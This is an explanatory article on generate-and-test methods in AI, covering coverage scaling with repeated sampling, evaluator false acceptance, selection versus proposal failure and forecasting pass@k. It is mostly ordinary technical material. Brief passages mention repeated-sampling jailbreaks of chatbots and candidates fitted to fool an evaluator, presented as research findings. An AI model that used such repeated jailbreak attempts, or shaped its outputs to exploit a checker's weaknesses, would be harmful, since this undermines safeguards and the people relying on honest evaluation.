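# When a Crude Candidate Generator Paired with a Strong Evaluator Is Enough

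## What generators, evaluators and selection rules are

Generate-and-test is a way of solving problems in which one process proposes many possible answers and another checks them. Most of the answers can be wrong, as long as at least one is right and the check identifies it. The method is older than modern AI, but it has become more important because language models can generate thousands of attempts at a problem.

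AlphaCode, which DeepMind built to enter programming contests, is an example. A contest problem describes a task in prose and gives a few example inputs with the correct outputs, while the organisers keep a larger set of tests hidden. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system wrote up to a million programs for each problem and discarded every program that failed an example, which removed about 99% of them. Tens of thousands could remain, so the system ran those on further inputs, grouped programs with identical outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten. It solved 21.0% of a validation set with a thousand programs per problem and 34.2% with a million. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passed the examples.

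The language model here is the generator, the part that proposes candidates. A random search can fill the same role, and so can an enumerator, which lists possibilities in a fixed order. The evaluator accepts, rejects or scores each candidate against a specification, which states what counts as correct. The evaluator may be a set of tests, a proof checker, a reward model (a network trained to predict how good an answer is), a language model acting as judge, or a person. The selection rule determines which candidate the system returns, for example the first accepted or the highest scored.

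AlphaCode's own evaluator was weak because it had only a handful of examples to check against. The hidden tests determined whether AlphaCode had succeeded, and it could not use them before submitting. Much of the difficulty with generate-and-test comes from this kind of gap between the check a system can run and the correctness people want.

### Verdicts and rankings

An evaluator can judge each candidate separately, or it can help to choose among candidates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reserves the word "verification" for the first and calls the second "ranking". If every candidate is wrong, verification can reject them all and leave the system without an answer. Ranking always puts some candidate first, so a separate check is needed to decide whether that candidate is good enough.

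Many systems use both. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) first uses "critics" to reject candidates one at a time, then a "comparator" to judge the survivors in pairs. The candidate that wins the most pairs is selected. A system can also rank candidates by adding up small verdicts on each one. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model predicts, without running its programs, what each would output on the public tests. The program with the most predicted passes is selected, and ties are broken at random.

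Changing only the selection rule can raise a system's score substantially. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. Choosing submissions at random from this pool scored 300 points out of 600. A tournament, in which a language model compared programs in pairs and the most frequent winners were submitted first, scored 447 from the same pool, enough for a gold medal. Submitting from the largest groups first, as AlphaCode did, also scored 300. Li and colleagues had suggested that large groups tend to be correct because wrong programs vary in their behavior much more than correct ones do. That reasoning fails when correct programs are rare and many candidates share a mistake,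 which may have happened on the harder olympiad problems.

### Three families of systems

In program synthesis, the candidates are programs, and the specification is often just a list of inputs with the desired outputs. The evaluator runs each program and compares its outputs with the desired ones. Older work mostly used small special-purpose languages or short snippets, which keep the space of programs manageable. Newer systems sample from language models. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives the arithmetic behind this change. A generator that writes random strings of length L from an alphabet of |Σ| symbols produces any given program with probability |Σ|<sup>−L</sup>. For 50 symbols and a program of only 20 characters, that means about 10<sup>34</sup> attempts on average, even with a perfect evaluator. A language model given the examples can put far more of its probability on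 programs that might fit them.

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The evaluator gives the generator no feedback. This method is usually used when there is no exact test, as with essays or informal mathematics. Sunkaraneni and colleagues replaced the single score with their critics and comparator and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with hidden tests. A single attempt by a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of the tasks, and the selector chose a correct one on 76.4%, missing an available correct patch on the other 2.6%.

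Verifier-guided search uses the evaluator's results to steer what the generator tries next. The evaluator may check part of an attempt, such as one step of a proof, or criticize a finished attempt. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revised finished proofs in response to criticism and entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote 384 proofs for each problem, and two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each. A proof passed only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. When none passed, the system used up to 16 of the best-ranked proofs, along with the judges' criticisms, to write 192 revisions. It did this for at most eight rounds. The system ranked the finalists by their mean score across 48 judgments. The entry earned 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal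 cutoff.

### Solve rate, true acceptance and false acceptance

Three probabilities describe a generator and an evaluator that gives verdicts. The solve rate, p, is the chance that one candidate from the generator is correct on a given task. The true acceptance rate, τ, is the chance that the evaluator accepts a correct candidate, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

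Suppose a candidate is correct with probability p = 0.01, and the evaluator accepts a correct candidate with probability τ = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability f = 0.1. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 10 are correct, and the evaluator accepts 9 of those along with 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Only 9 of the 108 accepted candidates are correct, even though the evaluator judges 90% of all candidates correctly. The share of accepted candidates that are correct, called the precision of acceptance, depends on the generator's p as much as on τ and f. Coverage, the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct, depends only on the generator and N. For independent draws, it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

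Researchers use these terms inconsistently. When Li and colleagues report that the test suites of earlier programming datasets had false positive rates of 30–60%, they mean that 30–60% of the programs that passed were wrong. This rate is one minus the precision of acceptance. In the example above it would be 92%, whereas f is 10%.

The value of f is an average over the wrong candidates that a particular generator produces, so it depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. A generator that makes subtler mistakes can raise f even if the evaluator stays the same.

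### What "crude" and "strong" can mean

People call a generator crude for at least three reasons, which need different remedies. One is that its solve rate is low. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of programming contest problems on the first try and 7.1% within 10,000 tries.

A generator may instead have a narrow range. On the same problems the Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues think had seen less code in training, produced no correct program in 10,000 tries. Their solve rate may not have been exactly zero, but these problems were effectively blind spots, tasks on which a generator has a zero or negligible chance of success. No evaluator can select an answer that never appears. A generator may also have a systematic bias and repeat the same mistake, which is especially harmful where the selection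 rule counts agreement as a sign of correctness. Uniformly random text is crude only in its solve rate, which is hopelessly low. It covers every program of its length and favours none of them.

"Strong" is at least as ambiguous. An evaluator that rejects everything has f = 0, but it is useless because τ is also 0. The 16-judge rule of Moshkov and colleagues shows how lowering f can also lower τ. If each judge independently passed half of all wrong proofs and 95% of correct ones, the full panel would pass about one wrong proof in 65,000 but only 44% of correct ones. That may be acceptable for a system that can keep generating, since it can make up for wrongly rejected proofs with more attempts.

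The gain in f is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because models acting as judges tend to make the same errors. At the olympiad's cutoff, the search judges put the entry's total at about 32 points, and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards reached about the same total. The official graders gave 30, and both groups of models had overscored the same two problems, which accounted for the whole excess.

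An evaluator may judge finished work exactly but give no information about work in progress. A password prompt, for example, accepts only the right password and doesn't indicate when the first seven characters of a wrong attempt are correct. Sunkaraneni and colleagues note that in reasoning, too, a verifier of completed outputs doesn't necessarily help in choosing among intermediate steps.

Evaluators also differ in how robust they are to candidates built to fool them. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) describes one precaution for programs that run industrial controllers. A model writes the tests first, and the researchers withhold them while the same model writes the code in a separate context, so it cannot tailor the code to those particular tests. A wrong program can still pass by accident, because a model that misreads the specification can make the same mistake in both the code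 and the tests.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and the check can grade solutions by degree. The list does not include robustness, so an evaluator could have all five properties on ordinary candidates and still fail on candidates that a person or training process has fitted to its weaknesses. Soundness requires the evaluator to reject every wrong candidate, whatever the generator proposes, which is a much stronger requirement than a low measured f.

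### Generate-and-test before language models

*Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, a 1951 paper by John von Neumann, gives a clear early example from statistics. It explains how to draw random numbers from a non-uniform distribution using a source that produces only uniform ones. Let g(x) be the wanted density on the interval from 0 to 1, and let a be a scaling factor chosen so that a·g(x) never exceeds 1. The method draws two uniform numbers, X and Y, keeps X if Y ≤ a·g(X), and otherwise discards both and starts again. The chance of keeping a given X is proportional to g(X), so the kept numbers follow the wanted distribution exactly, even though only the test uses any information about g.

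The method can require many draws. With the best choice of a, the share of draws kept is the average height of g divided by its maximum, so if the density has a tall, narrow peak, almost every draw is rejected. Von Neumann's trick for a biased coin also works by discarding draws. Toss twice, discard heads-heads and tails-tails, and read heads-tails as heads and tails-heads as tails. The result is fair however biased the coin is, but each usable result takes at least four tosses on average, and about eleven if the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Successive tosses must be independent, and the method never ends if the coin has two heads.

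Early AI researchers defined a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of potential solutions. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956, searched for proofs in a similar way and found them for 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*. The difficulty was the number of possibilities. In chess, a program can easily recognise checkmate, but nobody knew how to generate only winning moves, and the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move.

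Researchers responded mostly by making the generator less crude. Dendral, a Stanford project of the 1960s, inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Its generator was proven to produce every structure consistent with the given atoms exactly once. Larger molecules had far too many possible structures to test, so a planning stage ruled out whole classes of them before the generator started.

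### Why checking is often easier than producing

To check a filled sudoku grid, one looks at nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks. Filling it in may require trying many combinations and backtracking. Checking is easier because it involves only one candidate, which a producer has to find among all the others. The same is true of factorisation. One multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the factors by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions. Adding two digits to the number makes the range of divisors to try ten times as long and barely lengthens the multiplication.

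A recent mathematical result shows the same imbalance on a larger scale, because it is quick to check but finding it took a good generator. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map must be invertible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it by machine in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), dated the same day. A person can also check it by computing that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the map sends three different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao judged it highly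 unlikely that brute force would find such a map, since more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant must all be zero.

Sometimes checking is easy only because somebody did the work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a coding problem. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Von Neumann thought random digits were more trouble to test than to produce.

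Evaluation is even harder relative to generation for long-term plans. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to assess in a general population. A city's thirty-year transport plan is harder still to evaluate, because the city can carry out only one plan and nobody can see how the rejected ones would have turned out. A generator could write ten thousand such plans in an afternoon, and a panel of experts could score them all within weeks. But the scores would measure how convincing the plans look today, and the panel would have to wait decades to learn its τ and f.

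## Coverage and how it grows with more samples

The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, is one minus the chance that all N tries fail. The first correct candidate takes 1/p tries on average. Call this average W. The generator always makes a first try, and with probability 1 − p that try fails and it needs another W tries on average, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

If each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 samples on average, but 1,000 samples give coverage of only about 63%, because unlucky runs can last much longer than the average. With 5,000 samples coverage is about 99.3%, and every further 2,300 samples cut the remaining chance of failure tenfold. In general, about 3/p samples give 95% coverage and 4.6/p give 99%. A generator with half the success rate therefore needs twice as many samples, which is often practical when each sample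 takes little compute. Sampling becomes impractical when p is around 10<sup>−34</sup>, as it is for random 20-character programs.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p stays the same. Repeated samples from one language model with a fixed prompt nearly meet both conditions. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A problem's solve rate differed between sessions by barely more than chance would produce, and the estimated dependence between tries was 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula does not apply to systems that revise earlier attempts, because p changes from one try to the next.

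### Tasks of uneven difficulty

The average solve rate across a benchmark's tasks does not determine coverage. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0. The average is 0.1, for which the formula predicts 65% coverage with 10 samples and 99.5% with 50. Actual coverage is 45% with 10 samples and 50% with 50, and more samples cannot raise it above 50%.

Applying the formula to an average solve rate gives an upper bound on coverage. Easy tasks produce most of the successes, but once a task has a correct candidate, further successes on it add nothing to coverage. Bay and Yearick prove the general result with Jensen's inequality. The failure probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> is a convex function of p, so its average over the tasks is at least as high as its value at the average p. For more than one sample, the formula is exact only if every task is equally hard. As N grows,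 coverage approaches the share of tasks whose solve rate is above zero.

Uneven difficulty distorts waiting times even more. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) analyses a system that takes tasks in random order and keeps trying each one until it succeeds. It shows how to use the coverage curve to calculate the number of tasks solved within a total budget. In the example above, such a system would solve one task on average before getting stuck on an impossible one. If it moved to a new task after every try, it would solve about 100 tasks in 1,000 tries.

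In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics 27% of the time on average. Based on its solve rate for each problem, 10 tries give 61% coverage. Coverage would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Even perfect results on the other 84 would have given only 66%.

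A generator that almost never succeeds may still succeed with more samples. The table extends the comparison using the same model and problems. Brown and colleagues measured coverage at 100 and 10,000 samples, and the figure for 1,000 comes from *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026).

| Samples per problem | Coverage if all problems were equally hard | Measured coverage |
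|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 61% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 83% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 93% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 98% |

Most of the 44 problems went unsolved with 10 samples but were solved within 10,000, which left only two unsolved.

Extra samples do not always increase coverage like this. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), a paper on AI for scientific discovery, reports that coverage from brute-force sampling stopped growing even though the average attempt had a non-trivial success rate, and attributes the plateau to uneven difficulty. The success rate and coverage are only loosely comparable because the paper measures them by different standards.

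### The Large Language Monkeys experiment

The MATH figures above all rest on samples that Brown and colleagues collected for *Large Language Monkeys* in 2024 to see how far repeated sampling alone could take the models of the time. They used five sets of tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), MATH, mathematics problems stated in the proof-checking language Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real software issues (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, two Llama-3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem.

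An attempt at a software issue takes more computation because the model has to navigate and edit a codebase over many turns, so the researchers limited this part to 250 attempts per issue. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. If every attempt had a 15.9% chance of solving its issue, about 25 attempts per issue would have solved nearly all of them.

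Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same software framework, solved 26.7% for $51. These prices and models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that a lower solve rate per attempt can be worth accepting if the price per attempt is lower by a larger proportion.

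All these figures depend on what the evaluator counted as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3% of the issues gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code, although excluding those issues changed the figures little. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some solutions that the dataset lists as correct, which lowers the measured solve rate.

MATH grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success. Coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and lucky guesses probably account for part of the increase. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning behind over 90% of the 105 correct answers they checked, but those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems, so they provide little evidence about Pythia's reasoning.

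In most of the experiments, coverage c rose with the number of samples k roughly as c ≈ exp(ak<sup>b</sup>), where a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. The negative logarithm of coverage therefore follows a power law, shrinking by the same factor each time k grows tenfold. For example, if coverage is 10% with one sample and b = −0.3, it rises to 32% with 10 samples, 56% with 100, 75% with 1,000 and 86% with 10,000. In the middle of that range, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points.

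The fit was only approximate, and poor on the Lean problems. The researchers noticed that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. This means that weak and strong models in a family needed roughly the same multiple of samples to move from one given level of coverage to another.

### Where the power law comes from

The power law is surprising because the failure rate on a single task falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on individual problems, using Pythia's attempts at MATH and repeated attempts to "jailbreak" chatbots into complying with harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially, but the average over problems followed a power law because a few problems had extremely low solve rates.

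Suppose the tasks' solve rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after N tries is the integral of (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> from 0 to 1, which is 1/(N + 1). So 10% of tasks remain unsolved after 9 tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. A single task with p = 0.5 would have about a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after only 10 tries. Roughly, N tries solve the tasks whose solve rate is well above 1/N and leave those below it unsolved. The number still unsolved therefore depends on how many tasks have solve rates close to zero.

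Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. Suppose that the density of solve rates p is approximately Cp<sup>b−1</sup> near zero, where b and C are positive constants. For large N and small p, (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> is close to e<sup>−Np</sup>, and integrating Cp<sup>b−1</sup>e<sup>−Np</sup> over p gives CΓ(b)N<sup>−b</sup>, where Γ is the gamma function. The average failure rate therefore falls as a power law with exponent b. So does the negative logarithm of coverage, which almost equals the failure rate when coverage is near 100%. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a true power law in coverage implies this density near zero. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), Noam Levi had already derived a power law from one family of distributions.

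With exponent b, halving the failure rate requires 2<sup>1/b</sup> times as many samples, as Bay and Yearick point out. This is twice as many if b = 1 and four times as many if b = 0.5, and the same factor applies to each further halving. For a single task with p = 0.001, by contrast, each halving takes another 693 samples, however many have already been drawn.

The theory also explains an exception, in which the success rate of attempts to jailbreak Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every prompt worked within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the rise in the average.

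The theorem assumes a smooth density of solve rates, but a benchmark has a finite number of tasks, and some may have a solve rate of exactly zero. With enough samples, the failure rate on such a benchmark must level off at the share of impossible tasks. It finally approaches that level exponentially, at a speed set by the hardest solvable task, so a power law can describe only part of the curve. The shape of the distribution near zero is also hard to observe, since 10,000 samples cannot measure solve rates much below one in 10,000.

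### Forecasting coverage

With n samples for each task, one can estimate coverage directly for any number of samples k up to n. If C of a task's n samples are correct, the estimate for that task is the chance that k samples drawn at random from the n, without replacement, include at least one correct sample. Estimates for k greater than n are extrapolations.

Singh and Singh prove that n samples per task generally do not determine coverage at more than n samples, even with unlimited tasks. For example, 16 tries will usually all fail whether a task's chance of success per try is 1/1,000 or 1/100,000. But 1,000 tries would solve the first task 63% of the time and the second only 1%.

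Singh and Singh calculated which failure rates at 1,000 samples were compatible with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on MATH at 16 samples per problem. The compatible rates ranged from 0.09% to 16.8%, while the rate from the full data was 6.7%. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrowed to 6.6–6.8%. These ranges leave out the statistical noise from having only 128 problems, so a real evaluation would be less certain.

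To estimate the average solve rate, Bay and Yearick recommend only about two samples per problem and as many problems as the budget allows. Forecasting coverage at large sample counts requires more samples per problem, and adding problems cannot replace them.

Forecasting coverage as a single number requires an assumption about the distribution of solve rates. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume a beta distribution, a flexible family with two parameters, and give most of the samples to the problems with the fewest successes so far. Their forecasts were closer than those of two earlier methods to the coverage measured from 10,000 samples per problem. The worst method, which fitted a straight line to log coverage against log number of samples, often predicted coverage above 100%.

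The beta distribution did less well in tests in 2026. Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the results of 64 samples per problem and used it to forecast the failure rate at 1,000 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the forecast was 8.7%, while the rate in the full data was about 6.6%. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001%, while the actual rate was about 0.2%. Nearly all of that failure came from one problem out of 127, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 tries. A smooth curve fitted to the whole set gave that problem far too little weight. The tests did not give hard problems extra samples, as the full method does, so they tested only the assumed shape of the distribution.

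Iyengar's results are more encouraging about forecasting in general. From 32 samples per problem on MATH and CodeContests, the power law of Brown and colleagues predicted coverage at up to 8,192 samples, 256 times as many, with an average error of only 2.6 percentage points. The beta distribution's average error was 3.3 points. The power law may have done better here because its fitted curve levels off below 100%, while a straight line keeps rising.

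Forecasts can't distinguish a solve rate of zero from a very small one. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 tries on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, which suggests only that the solve rate on each is probably below 0.0003. Singh and Singh found that treating these solve rates as exactly zero gives a failure rate of 71% at 1,000 samples, while allowing for small positive values gives 68%. The gap would widen with more samples.

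A forecast also applies only to the generator that supplied the data. Iyengar treated 175 software agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified as 175 attempts at each issue. The better methods predicted coverage to within about 2 points from a random selection of agents. When given only a few of the oldest agents, every method predicted far too little coverage, because later agents were much stronger.

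Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) made a forecast of this kind for a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 points and the last added only 1.5, so Epoch AI guessed that coverage would level off below 50%. All the models it had tried solved 57% between them, and it put their combined limit below 70%.

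As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and all 1,000 tries failed. That is strong evidence that the solve rates were not all around 1%. But if each rate had been one in 1,000, there would still have been a 37% chance that every try would fail.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on a corrected version of the same part of the benchmark. The forecast was about the models of 2025, so a later model's score does not refute it. The corrections cast more doubt on it, because they addressed errors in 42% of the original problems, and Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10%. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, a generator that always finds the right answer still has a measured solve rate of zero on it. All scores rose on the corrected version, so the evaluator probably caused part of the apparent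 limit.

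## How coverage failures show up

When a system fails a task, either the generator produced no correct candidate, or it produced one and the system returned something else. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call these proposal failure and selection failure. A better evaluator can fix a selection failure, but a proposal failure requires more attempts or a different generator.

### Proposal failure and selection failure

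Sampling eight patches and selecting one raised GPT-5.4 nano's score on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 76.4%. The system still failed on 118 issues. Of these, 105 were proposal failures, where none of the eight patches was correct. The other 13 were selection failures, where a correct patch was generated but not selected, so a perfect selector would have fixed only about one failure in nine.

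Better selection could help other combinations more. Eight attempts by Gemma-4-31B produced a correct patch for 74.8% of the issues, but with a simpler selector, the system returned one for only 61.0%, so more than a third of its failures were selection failures. In another test, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the candidates from Qwen3.6-27B fixed and gave the judging model access to the code repository. Coverage therefore stayed at 79.2%, but the share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

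Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that high coverage does not make the correct candidate recognisable. Suppose there are M possible answers, all correct except one, and the generator proposes each equally often. For any two answers i and j, a useful judge must prefer j more than half the time if i is wrong, and i more than half the time if j is wrong. But the generator's samples look the same in both cases, so a judge with no other information must behave the same way in both and cannot meet both requirements.

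In that construction a random choice is nearly always right, so it does little harm that the judge has no information about correctness. The same argument works if only one answer in 100 is correct. A thousand samples would almost certainly include a correct one, but a judge with no other information would select a correct one only 1% of the time on average. Information about correctness has to come from somewhere else, such as tests, a proof checker or knowledge of the subject.

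More samples can't reduce proposal failure below the share of tasks with a solve rate of exactly zero. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call this share B and write the failure rate after k attempts as B + R<sub>k</sub>, where R<sub>k</sub> comes from all the other tasks and shrinks towards zero as k grows. With 16 attempts per issue, GPT-5.4 nano produced no correct patch for 20.8% of the issues. That figure is the sum of B and R<sub>16</sub>, so B could be anywhere from zero to about 20.8%.

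Counting failures this way requires the hidden tests, which a deployed system does not have, so its users usually have to infer coverage failures from less direct signs.

### Plateaus and silence

A plateau in coverage shows only that a modest increase in attempts will not help much. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised GPT-5.4 nano's coverage from 79.0% to 79.2%, which is one more issue. If each of the 105 issues unsolved after 8 attempts had a solve rate of 0.001, eight more attempts at each would be expected to solve 0.8 issues in total, about what happened, but 5,000 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Plateaus are easier to identify by comparing successive doublings of the number of attempts, because coverage plotted against the number itself always flattens eventually.

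On a single task, the corresponding sign is a long run in which the evaluator accepts nothing. If the evaluator is exact and N independent attempts have all failed, the 95% upper bound on the solve rate p is the value at which such a run would occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/N</sup>, which is close to 3/N for large N because ln 20 ≈ 3. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 failures and about 0.03% after 10,000.

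No number of failures brings the bound to zero. Ruling out a solve rate of one in a million takes three million failures.

The bound is weaker if the evaluator sometimes rejects correct candidates. If it accepts a correct candidate with probability τ, N rejections in a row limit only τp, the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(τN). If the evaluator accepts 44% of correct candidates, the bound is 6.8/N. If a fault in the test software makes it reject everything, the rejections give no information about the generator. Submitting an answer already known to be correct is an easy way to find such a fault.

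The bound is also misleading when someone runs many tasks and then looks only at those with no successes. Among 1,000 tasks that all have a solve rate of p = 3/N, about 50 will fail all N attempts by chance. The bound would put p below 3/N for those 50, so it would be on the edge of being wrong for every one of them. If the solve rates were slightly higher, fewer tasks would fail every attempt, but the bound would be wrong for all of those that did.

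Failures on several tasks can be combined to limit the average solve rate, but the result doesn't show how the rate differs between tasks. Epoch AI's 100 failed tries at each of ten mathematics problems imply that the ten solve rates add up to at most about 3%. The average is therefore at most about 0.3%, but a single problem could account for the full 3%.

### Repetition and unseen cases

A generator that keeps producing nearly the same candidate is concentrating its probability on a few answers, so it is unlikely to produce a correct one if those are wrong. If a thousand samples contain only 12 distinct answers, the evaluator has only 12 to check. Finding 900 distinct answers instead would suggest that many others have yet to appear.

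Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next sample will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is n<sub>1</sub>/N, where n<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in N samples. If 1,000 programs fall into 40 groups by their outputs, and five of the groups contain a single program, the chance that the next program behaves in a new way is about 0.5%.

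If kind i has probability p<sub>i</sub>, it appears exactly once in N samples with probability Np<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>N−1</sup>. Summing over all kinds and dividing by N gives the sum of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>N−1</sup>, which is the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after N − 1 samples.

When no correct answer has appeared, any correct answers are among the unseen kinds, so the estimate also indicates how large p could be. It does not indicate whether any unseen kind is correct. The result depends on how kinds are defined. Almost every long text is unique word for word, so treating each distinct text as its own kind would make n<sub>1</sub>/N close to 1 even for a generator that always makes the same mistake. Grouping programs by their outputs avoids this, provided the inputs are varied enough to tell different programs apart.

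Unseen cases matter most when the aim is to find every example of something. Fuzzing, for instance, searches for software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. The generator is crude, but crashes are easy to recognise. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on nearly 300 open-source programs with LibFuzzer and AFL. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines by some factor, perhaps two. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a linear fit to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation in the number of extra vulnerabilities found.

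This pattern would arise if bugs were spread evenly over orders of magnitude of p, with as many between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 as between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Testing N inputs finds roughly the bugs with p above 1/N, so each tenfold increase in N adds the same number. This is the limiting case b = 0 of the density Cp<sup>b−1</sup> from the previous section, and each doubling of N finds C ln 2 more bugs.

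Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical case in which Google has stopped finding bugs after a month on 25,000 machines. It then uses 100 times as many machines for another month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker would now need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. This gives Google some protection, but the failure to find more bugs on 25,000 machines did not mean that the software was free of critical bugs.

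Böhme and Falk simulated the machines in their study. They divided the recorded times by two to represent twice as many machines, which ignores coordination overhead, so real machines would take longer. Their result also concerns one fuzzer with a fixed method, and a different generator may easily produce inputs that this fuzzer almost never would.

### Shared blind spots

Adding a second model helps with a blind spot only if it solves problems that the first model fails on. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the same MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Much of this correlation can come from easy problems that both models solve, so by itself it does not show how much a second model would help on the hard ones.

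Iyengar derives a more direct test. Suppose model A has N attempts per task, and some of them go to model B instead. Each task is weighted by (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)<sup>N</sup>, the chance that A would fail every time. Giving B a small share of the attempts raises coverage if the weighted average of log(1 − p<sub>B</sub>) is lower than that of log(1 − p<sub>A</sub>), where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the models' solve rates on each task. As N grows, almost all the weight falls on the tasks that A cannot solve.

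A model that is worse on average can therefore be a valuable addition. Suppose A can solve 70% of tasks and B only 40%. If A can solve every task that B can, the combination still cannot exceed 70%. If 15% of all tasks are solvable by B but not by A, the ceiling rises to 85%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove more generally that the failure rate of a group of models cannot fall below the share of tasks on which every model has a solve rate of zero.

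Their results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that this share could be substantial. Average solve rates for four models from three developers ranged from 53.8% to 68.4%, but their coverage with eight attempts ranged only from 74.8% to 79.2%. These totals do not show whether the models failed on the same issues. If they did, the cause could be a shared weakness or the way some issues are posed and tested.

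### Success on impossible tasks

An imperfect evaluator can make a blind spot look like success, whereas plateaus and silence at least look like failure. When p = 0, every candidate is wrong, so every accepted candidate is an evaluator error. The precision of acceptance, τp/(τp + f(1 − p)), is then zero for any positive f.

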